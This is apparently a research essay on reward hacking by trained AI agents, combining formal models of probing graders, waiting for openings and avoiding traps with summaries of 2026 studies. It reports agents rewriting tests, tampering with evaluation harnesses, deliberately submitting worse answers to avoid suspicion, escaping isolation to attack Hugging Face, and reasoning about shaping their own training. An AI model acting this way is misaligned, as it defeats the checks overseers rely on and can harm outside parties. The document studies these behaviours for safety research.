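In an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, honest work yields a total reward of $rT$ and tampering yields $T - k$, so tampering yields more when $k < (1-r)T$. With $r = 0.6$ and 40 steps, the preparation must take fewer than 16 steps. If the agent learns of the exploit halfway through, it has 20 steps left and must prepare in fewer than 8. An exploit can therefore be worth pursuing at the start of an episode but not later.

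This trade-off is different for a coding agent that gets a single score at the end. Honest work earns nothing per step either, so the agent loses no immediate reward by preparing. It only uses up steps it could have spent on the repair. If the agent has plenty of steps, or won't fix the bug anyway, even a long preparation may be worthwhile.

### Waiting for an opening

An agent can also do nothing to bring an opening about. Consider a policy that works honestly until the test file becomes writable and then rewrites the tests. On any history without an opening, it chooses each action with the same probability as the honest policy. If $q$ is the probability that an opening appears during the episode, and honest work from that point on would still have scored 0.6, the returns are

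$$\hat{J} = 0.6 + 0.4q \qquad \text{and} \qquad J^* = 0.6 - 0.6q.$$

Waiting therefore never lowers the agent's proxy return, and raises it whenever $q$ is above zero. If an opening has a 1% chance of appearing at each of 40 steps, $q$ is about 0.33. The proxy return then rises to about 0.73, while the true return falls to about 0.40.

No test that ends before the opening can distinguish this agent from an honest one, because until then both produce each history with the same probability. A longer test helps only if it includes an opening. If openings appear once in 10,000 steps, a 40-step test contains one about 0.4% of the time, and a developer would need about 750 such tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. An agent that prepares while it waits is easier to catch, since writing replacement tests in advance leaves a record.

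Rare openings also make the waiting policy harder to learn. At the same rate, exploiting every opening raises the average training score by only $0.004 \times 0.4 = 0.0016$. A model of training might therefore predict that the agent never learns to exploit the opening, even though the best possible policy would.

Developers can set traps, which are openings that give a score of 0 to an agent that uses them. If a fraction $m$ of openings are traps and the agent can't tell them apart, exploiting an opening scores $1 - m$ on average. At $m = 0.4$ this is no better than the 0.6 from honest work. A probe that distinguishes traps from real openings is also most valuable at this fraction, where it raises the expected score by $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Traps therefore work best when the agent can't easily recognise them.

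### An experiment with a price on tampering

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested how a trained agent responds when tampering has a downside. In the gridworld DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It also has three artificial needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows over time. The agent earns extra reward whenever the sum of the squared needs falls, which is supposed to guide it towards the goal. One extra action lets it reset all three needs to zero directly.

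The table shows results for one rate of need growth, with 20 training runs at each price. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

| Price per reset | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |
| No reset action available | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

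A penalty of 0.1 was enough to restore the task, although Metoyer had predicted it wouldn't be. Metoyer didn't test any penalty between 0.01 and 0.1, so the change could have come anywhere in that range. Learning was slower at 0.1 than without the reset action.

The best policy for this reward would have solved the task even when resets were free. Without discounting, the total extra reward is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le D_0 = 3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75,$$

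where $D_t$ is the sum of the squared needs at step $t$. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds with discounting. An agent that never reaches the goal can therefore earn at most 0.75. On every one of 200 sampled layouts, some route to the goal with one or two resets earned at least 1.48. In a simplified version of the grid, free resets improved the best possible return by only 0.012, and the best policy stopped using them above a price of about 0.011.

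The reward favoured solving the task, so the trained agents failed because of how they learned. Their actions remained close to random, and when pressing the reset carried no penalty, they pressed it less often than a purely random policy would. Metoyer therefore considers it safer to say that they failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper. One possible reason is that resetting the needs removes most of the reward for picking up the key and opening the door. Agents trained on the task reward alone solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, so the guidance was worse than no guidance once the agent could tamper with it.

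This is evidence against predicting behaviour from the best policy alone. It is less informative about probing and waiting, because the reset was available from the first step and gave its reward immediately. The environment also penalized every reset, whereas a developer would have to detect tampering before penalizing it.

In the repair task, penalizing the exploit can also discourage probing. If a later audit always catches rewritten tests and deducts $f$ from the score, a probe is worth $p(1 - f - h)$. With the original numbers, probing stops being worthwhile when the deduction reaches 0.15, but it takes a deduction of 0.4 to deter an agent that already knows the grader is weak.

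### Published models that come close

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* cites a 2016 model by Krueger and colleagues in which the agent incurs a fixed cost to query its reward. This query cost resembles the cost $c$, except that a query reveals a reward and a probe reveals whether an exploit would work. In the corrupt-reward MDPs of Everitt and colleagues, a Bayesian agent learns about corruption, but does so to maximise the true reward.

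*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) models an agent that learns its reward function while acting. A learning process $\rho$ assigns a probability to each reward function $R$ given the complete history $h_n$, and the agent maximises the average of

$$\sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

The agent's actions affect both how well it does and which reward function it learns. The paper shows that such an agent may choose a policy that is certain to do worse than another under every candidate reward function. Suppose one policy scores 0.9 under $R_1$ and 0.3 under $R_2$, and leads the agent to learn $R_2$. Another scores 0.8 under $R_1$ and 0.2 under $R_2$, and leads it to learn $R_1$. The agent judges each policy by the reward function that policy leads it to learn, so it prefers the second, at 0.8, to the first, at 0.3, although the first scores higher under both functions.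 This models an agent that manipulates what it learns about its goal. In the probing example, the agent can only find out whether the grader is weak or strong, not change it.

None of these models combines a choice to probe the grader with a later choice to exploit it, in a setting where the designer wanted the agent to satisfy the grader honestly. A POMDP can represent that combination without new mathematics. The remaining dispute is whether the value of information alone predicts what trained agents do, or whether a model of how they learn is also necessary.

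### Experiments that would settle it

A direct experiment would train agents on tasks in which a known share of graders are weak, weak and strong graders look the same at first, and each probe carries a fixed reward penalty. If honest work succeeds 60% of the time and the penalty is 0.05, agents should start probing when the share of weak graders rises above 12.5%, and should exploit without probing above about 92%. Changing the penalty and the difficulty of the task should move both thresholds by predictable amounts. If it does, ordinary POMDP theory is enough. If agents fail to probe when probing would raise their expected reward, or keep probing when it wouldn't, the theory must also explain how agents learn.

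The experiment would have to count probes separately from exploits. *Incident-Arena* (2026) already uses three tiers, based on a language model's rating of how suspicious each run is. The first has a low threshold and covers attempts such as looking for solution files. The second has a higher threshold and covers strategies meant to pass the checks without the intended repair. The third covers exploits that also earn the award. The first tier also includes other questionable behaviour, so testing the probing calculation would need a narrower category.

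Researchers would also need to know what the agent believes about its grader. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied an environment where visible reward hacking appeared only in models that also showed measurable signs of predicting what their evaluator would accept. This fits the idea that models learn about the grader before they exploit it, but more capable models might just be better at both predicting and exploiting it.

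Changing the agent's belief directly would give stronger evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses training to implant beliefs about what graders prefer, such as double quotation marks in code, then checks whether the model conforms. The researchers scanned about 26,000 responses from models trained to reward hack and found only one in which the model considered that the implanted information might be false. The same method could give otherwise identical agents different beliefs about how often graders are weak. If the training changed only those beliefs, the probing calculation would predict which agents should start to probe.

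Experiments on whether agents wait for an opening have to continue past the point where it appears. Researchers could train agents in environments where the test file becomes writable at varying steps, and compare them with agents trained where it never does. They could then test both groups with openings that come later than any in training. Hiding the permission change from some agents' histories would show whether they respond to the opening itself or just change their behaviour late in an episode.

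## Whether longer tasks in themselves produce more reward hacking

A longer task gives an agent more chances to cheat, so we should expect more reward hacking in long episodes even if length has no effect on the agent itself. If an agent hacks with probability $p$ at each of $n$ steps, independently of what came before, the share of episodes with at least one hack is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If an agent has an independent probability $p = 0.01$ of hacking at each step, the chance of at least one hack is about 18% over 20 steps and 55% over 80 steps, although the agent's tendency to hack never changes. To show that length matters in itself, a study has to find a departure from this baseline and rule out other things that change with length, mainly the number of opportunities to hack, the agent's memory and the difficulty of the task.

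The hackability theorems have no condition on episode length, so they give no reason to expect longer tasks in themselves to produce more hacking. Longer tasks should produce more hacking if they give the agent more access to a grader it can change, or if they leave more of its work unchecked. The view based on the optimisation horizon predicts that an agent trained on rewards many steps away will learn exploits that an agent trained on a short horizon doesn't, regardless of the length of the task on which researchers later test it.

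### Timing under a constant rate

A constant rate also implies that, in runs that contain a hack, the median first hack should come no later than halfway through. If half of all runs contain a hack, the median should be 42% of the way through.

*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, reports that the median first breach of a permission came 42% of the way through a run. This gives no sign that agents become more likely to breach permissions as a run goes on. The exploit attempts that Zheng and colleagues collected came at a median of 60%, later than a constant rate would produce. But an agent that stops once its exploit works shortens its run, which makes the attempt look late.

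Comparing the lengths of valid and rule-breaking runs can also mislead. In *BABA-Bench*, runs that achieved every required outcome but broke a rule averaged 80 steps, against 56 for valid runs. Between runs of the same model in the same scenario, the difference was only 6 steps. Most of the 24-step gap therefore came from differences between models and scenarios.

The rate of rule-breaking can also fall as a run continues. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) placed agents in conflicts between helping and following rules, and found that after the sixth round they moved from violations to stalling. This could happen without any agent changing its behaviour, if those most inclined to break the rules had already done so. Both studies concern rule-breaking in general, not reward hacking, but the same statistical problems apply to reward hacking.

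### Exploit rates on chained tasks

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, published in May 2026, varied the length of tasks. Its four families of tasks are building a data pipeline, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family has six steps. Agents did the steps separately or in chains of up to seven, in which later steps need the output of earlier ones. The exploits included reading leftover answer files, forging intermediate results and editing the code that measured performance.

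Across 13 models, exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four steps, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

A constant rate of hacking per step wouldn't produce a jump at five steps. At 2% per step, for example, the share of chains with a hack would rise only from 7.8% at four steps to 9.6% at five. But the fifth step is also the first one graded on data or tests that the agent can't see, so the agent can no longer check its own work. The paper attributes the jump to this change, and the lack of any further rise at six and seven steps fits that explanation. Putting a hidden check at step two in some chains would show whether the jump comes from hidden grading or from the length of the chain.

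The 8.1% is also lower than the baseline predicts. If we treat each model's overall exploit rate as its rate per step, five independent steps should produce a hack in about 19% of chains on average. The observed rate may be lower because hacks cluster in a few chains, leaving fewer chains with any. The sample is also small. With five chains per model at each length, 8.1% is about five chains out of 65, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3% to 17%.

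Exploit rates rose more steeply with chain length in models trained mainly by reinforcement learning, but length may not affect these models differently. Even if every step has the same independent chance of an exploit, the chance of at least one exploit rises more steeply for models with a higher rate per step. Over five steps, a rate of 0.6% per step gives a 3% chance of at least one exploit, while a rate of 13.9% gives a 53% chance.

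### Differences at the same length

Those two rates belong to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating example answers, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero hacked more in all four task families, by 12 to 15 percentage points. V3 would be as likely to hack at least once in about 25 independent steps as R1-Zero is in a single step. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models' later training differed in other ways too. It also doesn't show whether the length of training episodes matters.

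Removing opportunities for exploits also had a large effect. The benchmark's hardened version restricted file access, randomised intermediate outputs, verified each step and protected the grader. These measures cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). If the exploit risk per step were constant within each version, a hardened task would have to be about eight times as long as an ordinary one to carry the same risk. This supports the view that a formal model should include the grader as something the agent can reach and change.

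The benchmark also has hard versions of its tasks, with more data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on these, compared with 12 on the standard versions. The third column of the table shows the exploit rate we would expect on hard tasks if the number of calls changed but the chance of a hack per call did not.

| Model | Standard tasks | Expected from extra calls | Hard tasks |
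|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.2% | 13.8% |
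| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |

The paper interprets the rise on hard tasks as a threshold effect, in which exploits become attractive once honest work is difficult enough. For the seven models that hacked most often, the extra calls are enough to explain the rise, since the models' expected average on hard tasks is 14.8% and the observed average is 14.5%. For the other six, the expected average is 0.9% and the observed average is 3.0%, so something besides the number of calls probably matters. However, these six models each hacked in only a few runs, and the calculation assumes the same call counts for every model.

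### Memory across ten games

*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, also from May 2026, gives better evidence that an agent's tendency to hack can change during an episode. It tested GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 20 sequences each of ten Wordle games, with memory carried over from game to game. Models often needed several games to find the hidden solution file, and then used it almost every time.

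A constant rate of cheating can't produce both results. If a model cheated at the same rate in every game, and that rate was 95% after its first cheat, it would also cheat in the first game 95% of the time. Something in the history must therefore affect what the model does next.

Counting only whether a sequence contains a hack would hide this effect. Suppose that an agent has a 20% chance of finding the file in each game. Then 89% of ten-game sequences contain a hack, whether the agent remembers the file and uses it from then on or starts afresh each time. But the average number of games with a hack per sequence is 6.4 with memory and 2 without. The paper's leaderboard, which covers 12 models, records whether a hack occurred anywhere in three games, so it can't be used to measure the effect of memory.

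The paper describes hacking as addictive, but the agent may repeat it only because knowing where the file is reduces a search through directories to a single command. The experiment had no comparison group without memory. It would also help to test a new agent that knows the file's location but has never cheated. If that agent used the file just as often, knowledge would be enough to explain the pattern. Either way, a model whose state includes the history can represent the change, so this result doesn't require any of the newer views.

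A separate experiment tested five models at five difficulty levels within single games. Hack rates rose with difficulty for most models and games. In Tower of Hanoi, the harder levels had more disks, and each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. But the harder levels of Wordle allowed fewer guesses, so difficulty can encourage hacking without making the task longer. This fits the earlier calculations, in which an exploit gains more when honest work is less likely to succeed.

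### Editable graders and lasting changes

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three machine-learning tasks in workspaces where they could edit the evaluation script and read the test data. The models were TinyLlama 1.1B and Qwen1.5-7B, which are small and old by 2026 standards. When not told to cheat, the agents tried to change the evaluation in half of all episodes but never read test data during training.

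The 50% figure averages two types of agent, so it would be the same if one type always edited the evaluation script and the other never did. It counts any edit to the script as an attempt, whatever the reason. Scoring with a clean copy of the script stopped every manipulation of the evaluation from succeeding.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks, which succeeded in every episode through any route left open. Protecting the script from changes and blocking access to the test data each stopped only one of the two attacks, but together they stopped both. These results support modelling each route to the score separately, but the study didn't vary task length or difficulty, or test the effect of memory.

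An exploit can also matter more in a long process because its effects last. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, September 2026) audits run records from five systems. Four of them repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the code that runs a model, scores its results and decides which version to keep. In the fifth, ScientistOne, agents edit their task workspaces. GPT-5.6 Luna checked the records.

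| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Findings inherited by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine ran for 80 to 100 rounds, and some changes from the first ten rounds were still present in their final agents. Runs of up to 20 rounds accumulated little. But a constant rate of new changes would produce the same accumulation if later rounds seldom removed them. The long and short runs also came from different systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. ADAS had the largest share of rounds containing a finding, and it isn't one of the two long-running systems.

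The auditor's mistakes accumulate too. It flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits planted as test cases. If a round contained ten such edits, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 48%. Ordinary edits are probably easier to judge, because Wang, Zhang and Shao designed the harmless test cases to resemble tampering. Their definition of harness tampering is broader than reward hacking and includes changes such as attributing a result to the wrong version.

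The audit supports treating the grader as a variable that persists from round to round. A change to the grader in round 3 can affect every later score, even if the agent never tampers again. To show that selection favours such changes, we would also need to know how often harmless edits from the same rounds survive.

### Larger programs and longer searches

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent coding agents on much larger tasks. It asked them to build 30 programs, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set of tests that combined those features. The paper measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden tests.

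The 90th percentile of this gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$). The number of lines is also only a rough measure of how many steps an agent takes.

The tests covered larger programs less densely. Programs under 10,000 lines had an average of 53 visible tests, and programs over 25,000 lines had 54, although the larger group averaged about nine times as much code. The number of tests per thousand lines therefore fell from about 10 to just over 1. This supports the view that the problem comes from gaps in what the grader checks. That view is similar to the argument that coverage falls as developers add tools.

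Adding tests of combined features had mixed results, however. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for a database, rose by 25 points for a C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Deliberate exploits were rare, and many programs had features that failed to work together. Weaker models also had larger gaps. Much of the increase may therefore reflect the difficulty of building a large program rather than a greater tendency to exploit the tests.

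Zhao and colleagues also measured the gap as agents spent more steps on the same task, which holds the program and its tests fixed. The gap never disappeared, and in several set-ups the worst cases grew as the search continued. But a longer search also produces more candidate programs, and two of the three search methods favoured those with the best visible scores. On the C compiler task, one search produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but later selected a table of memorised answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

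If each new candidate has a 1% chance of being such an exploit, and the search always keeps any exploit it finds, about 18% of searches with 20 candidates will end with one. The agent's tendency to produce exploits is constant here too, and the higher rate comes from selection.

### Newer models and the length of training

Results on newer models don't settle the question. *BAITBENCH* (August 2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that GPT-5.4 took them in 50% of runs and a Claude Opus model in 76%. Rogero notes that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same way on METR's suite of software tasks. Neither result compares rates of reward hacking on short and long tasks.

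Longer runs may also include more occasions when an agent gets stuck. *Unfinished-Bench* (November 2026) examined 178 rule violations by agents that persist with unfinished work. In 52 of them, the agent found the normal procedure blocked and used one meant for exceptions. If agents also reward hack when they are blocked, the number of obstacles may matter more than the number of steps.

All these studies measured finished models or systems built from them, and none varied the length of training episodes, so they can't test the prediction that a longer optimisation horizon teaches more exploits. The closest evidence comes from the camera gridworld of Farquhar and colleagues, where a longer horizon led to more hacking. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that exploits may become more pronounced over many turns, but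 leaves multi-turn training to future work.

### An experiment that varies length alone

Researchers can adjust for length statistically. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of negotiation, agents with a user present were 2.9 percentage points more likely to mistreat the other party. Adjusting for the number of turns reduced this difference to 2.0 points. But an agent's behaviour partly determines how long a run lasts, so assigning the length at random would be better.

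Researchers could do this with the repair task by adding routine work that agents almost always complete correctly, such as reformatting unrelated files. Some agents would get 10 steps of routine work and others 80. Within each group, researchers would separately vary how many times the test file becomes writable, when it becomes writable, whether the agent keeps its memory between parts of the task, and how hard the bug is to fix. Varying the timing would ensure that late chances to edit the test file don't occur only in long tasks.

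The main measure should be the share of opportunities to hack that agents exploit, not the share of episodes with a hack. If longer tasks only add opportunities, this share should be the same after 10 routine steps as after 80. If it rises only when agents keep their memory of earlier steps, that history causes the rise. If it rises even without memory or added difficulty, length has an effect of its own. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power would take about 430 independent opportunities in each group, far more than the five chains per model at each length in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*.

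To test the effect of training, researchers could train copies of one model on either short or long episodes, with the same number of opportunities to hack the reward and the same rewards for doing so. A third group would train on the long episodes, but with each step optimised on its own. Because long episodes slow learning, training would continue until all three groups were equally good at honest repairs. All three would then take both short and long tests.

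If the model trained on long episodes exploits more openings on both tests, but the model trained one step at a time doesn't, the cause is the optimisation horizon. If both models trained on long episodes exploit more openings, the cause is something else about long episodes, such as the situations they contain. If the three models behave alike, longer training episodes have no effect of their own on reward hacking, at least for exploits of this kind.

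## Whether trained agents plan exploits or come across them

The calculations about probing and waiting solve for the policy with the highest proxy return, and the proofs about control incentives likewise assume an agent that maximises its objective. But training reinforces only what the agent has tried, and Metoyer's gridworld agents fell far short of the best policy for their reward. Whether the formal models predict behaviour therefore depends on how an agent comes to try an exploit. It may work out beforehand that certain steps would fool the grader, or it may take those steps for some other reason, score well, and take them again.

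### The odds of finding an exploit by chance

Suppose the repair doesn't require the build, but the agent happens to run it early in 1% of episodes. Suppose it also tries to rewrite the tests later in 1% of episodes, whether or not the file is writable. If the two events are independent, both happen in $0.01 \times 0.01$ of episodes, or 1 in 10,000. Training would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of producing the exploit at least once. If the exploit required a third step with the same odds, it would occur once in a million episodes.

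A single success also changes the agent very little. In the simplest model of REINFORCE, one adjustable weight sets the probability of each step, and only the complete exploit scores. If the exploit has one step, with probability $p$, training raises $p$ at an average rate of

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p^2 (1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. If it has two steps, each with probability $p$, the rate is

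$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, p^3 (1-p)^2.$$

The extra factor of $p$ appears because neither step earns any reward unless the other also happens. Starting from a probability of 1%, each step of a two-step exploit takes about 48 times as long to reach 50% as the single step of a one-step exploit.

Reasoning about the grader changes these odds, because the same thought makes both steps more likely. Let $z$ be the share of episodes in which the agent reasons this way, $s$ the chance that it then completes the exploit, and $a$ and $b$ the chances of the two steps in all other episodes. The exploit occurs with probability

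$$zs + (1-z)\,ab.$$

If the agent reasons about the grader in 1% of episodes and takes each step half the time in those episodes, $s$ is 0.25 and the exploit occurs in 26 episodes out of 10,000 instead of 1. Each step on its own rises only from 1% to about 1.5% of episodes, so a developer who counted the steps separately would miss most of the change. Reasoning about the grader in just 4 episodes out of 10,000 would produce as many complete exploits as chance does.

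### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides the most direct evidence that models act on beliefs about graders. It defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

To measure it, they train two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy reads that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that the company's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy reads the reverse. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens, and the documents describe only what each party prefers, never how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Let $u$ be how often the model uses a style when it believes that the grader prefers it and the rival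 party doesn't, and $v$ how often it uses that style when it believes the reverse. The measure is the gap in log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{u}{1-u} - \ln\frac{v}{1-v}.$$

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

Without the rival party, a model that learns that graders like double quotation marks may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please the users. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt also caused problems, since some models thought they were being tested, and one sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that.

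The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the pull towards the grader was stronger at the last checkpoint than at the first, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another experiment, the documents put the grader and the leadership on opposite sides of a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

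| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 24% | 40% | 0.7 |
| Late | 9% | 87% | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the checkpoint was already acting as if graders reward finishing.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the unit-test files. This training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so learning one kind of cheating had apparently made them more responsive to graders in general.

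Changes in the measure are more reliable than its absolute level. A model deliberately trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. The rise during o3's training was also smaller and less certain on a set of agentic programming exercises, which are closer to the repair task than short coding questions are. The bigger limitation is that choosing a quotation mark takes no preparation. The experiments show that models act on their beliefs about the grader, but not that they prepare exploits many steps ahead.

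### Grader reasoning that models do not write down

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also summarises findings from Anthropic's system cards, the reports the company publishes about its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Awareness of a grader needn't lead to any attempt to fool it, but if awareness in 5% of episodes led the agent to complete the two-step exploit a quarter of the time, it would occur about 126 times in 10,000 episodes.

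Claude Fable 5's internal representations differ between environments that are easy to hack and those that aren't, and this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a transcript, because the researchers altered the suspected cause and observed the effect. But steering can also disrupt other abilities, so the drop in reward doesn't show how much of the original reward came from exploits.

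One case from Claude Mythos Preview looks more like a plan. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution on the grounds that a perfect score would look suspicious. Accepting a lower score makes sense only if the agent expects someone to check. However, this is a single case, and the interpretation relies on the model's stated reasons.

### The July incident at Hugging Face

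In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, and that many of them were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. This differs from The Decoder's report at the time, which said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions.

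The agents soon had answers that, as far as METR could tell, would have passed. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way. They therefore put a great deal of work into passing this check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented, instead of using a cheat that would have succeeded. The agents' belief about the scorer can explain this extra work, but rewards from the actual scorer can't.

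The value of information could also explain the agents' interest in the scorer, though the calculation differs slightly from the one with a weak and a strong grader. Honest work scores 0 on an impossible task, so learning that the grader is strong doesn't give the agent a better option. Information becomes valuable when the agent has several exploits to choose from. For example, there might be four equally likely graders, each fooled by a different exploit, and the agent might get only one try. Guessing would then score 0.25 on average and knowing the grader would score 1, so the information would be worth 0.75.

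Other findings fit less well with agents that each maximise their own score. Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the rest of the group. An agent with an impossible task has little to lose by doing this, but it gains nothing either. METR found that agents joined the attack partly because they were inclined to help their peers. They were also careful about how their recorded actions would look to the scorer, but hardly at all about their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could have read. METR suggests this may be a habit from training, since OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning.

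The investigation also had limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the material in about 1,300 very long transcripts. They couldn't run new tests on the main model involved, and their investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### Reasoning about future training

An agent that plans might also look beyond the current episode. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, describe a model that occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how training on its present actions might change later models. For example, it considers that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely. They call this update-aware reasoning. According to a statement quoted by thezvi in *Misaligned!*, Apollo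 found it in about one or two of every thousand runs on tests that mentioned neither training nor future models.

In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals, by behaving well in training so that training does not change them. Their best guess is that this reasoning developed from thinking about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning.

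One or two in a thousand is rare, but it is 10 to 20 times the rate at which two independent steps, each with a 1% chance, would both happen. The comparison shows only that uncommon reasoning can matter. GLM-5.3's reasoning in these runs was about the effects of training, which is not evidence that it was preparing exploits.

### What chance, habit and persistence can explain

The figure of 1 in 10,000 often understates how likely an agent is to find an exploit by chance. In the original repair task, the agent has to run the build anyway, so only rewriting the tests depends on chance, and the exploit occurs in 1 in 100 episodes. An exploit can also develop in stages that each earn some reward, as the hidden code in MONA's loan summaries did.

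Persistence improves the odds even more. Suppose an agent keeps trying different things until one of them opens the test file, and then keeps trying until an edit makes the tests pass. If each try has a 1% chance of working and the agent makes up to 100 tries at each stage, it gets through both with probability

$$\big(1 - 0.99^{100}\big)^2 \approx 0.40.$$

An agent can therefore complete a two-step exploit in 40% of episodes without planning the second step when it takes the first. This requires that failed tries do no harm and that the file stays open once opened. Rogero reports that agents often escalate when developers block one way of cheating, which could result from persistence as easily as from a plan. OpenAI called the main model in the July incident highly persistent, and most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

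That incident also shows how one discovery can spread. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding an exploit, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would find it. Agents that can communicate then only have to copy it. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The number that took part is therefore weak evidence of how many would have found the exploit alone.

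A model can learn a habit that raises its score without reasoning about the grader. Rogero describes how OpenAI trained a model with a reward for a "nerdy" personality that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, and the habit grew when OpenAI used its answers to train later models. Rogero also argues that OpenAI reinforced cooperation on exploits before the July incident, because it continued to train models that were successfully hacking its internal systems. Agents with that history might look for exploits together on a new task even if none of them had worked out that doing so would be rewarded.

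A model's written reasoning doesn't conclusively show whether it planned an exploit. Rogero notes that 72% of hacking episodes in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* included an explicit rationale, but a model can also write a justification for something it has learned to do anyway. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compared training runs of Olmo 32b with and without a KL penalty, and found that written reasoning that didn't match the hack was more common with the penalty. The suggested hypothesis is that the model had memorised the hack to a greater degree.

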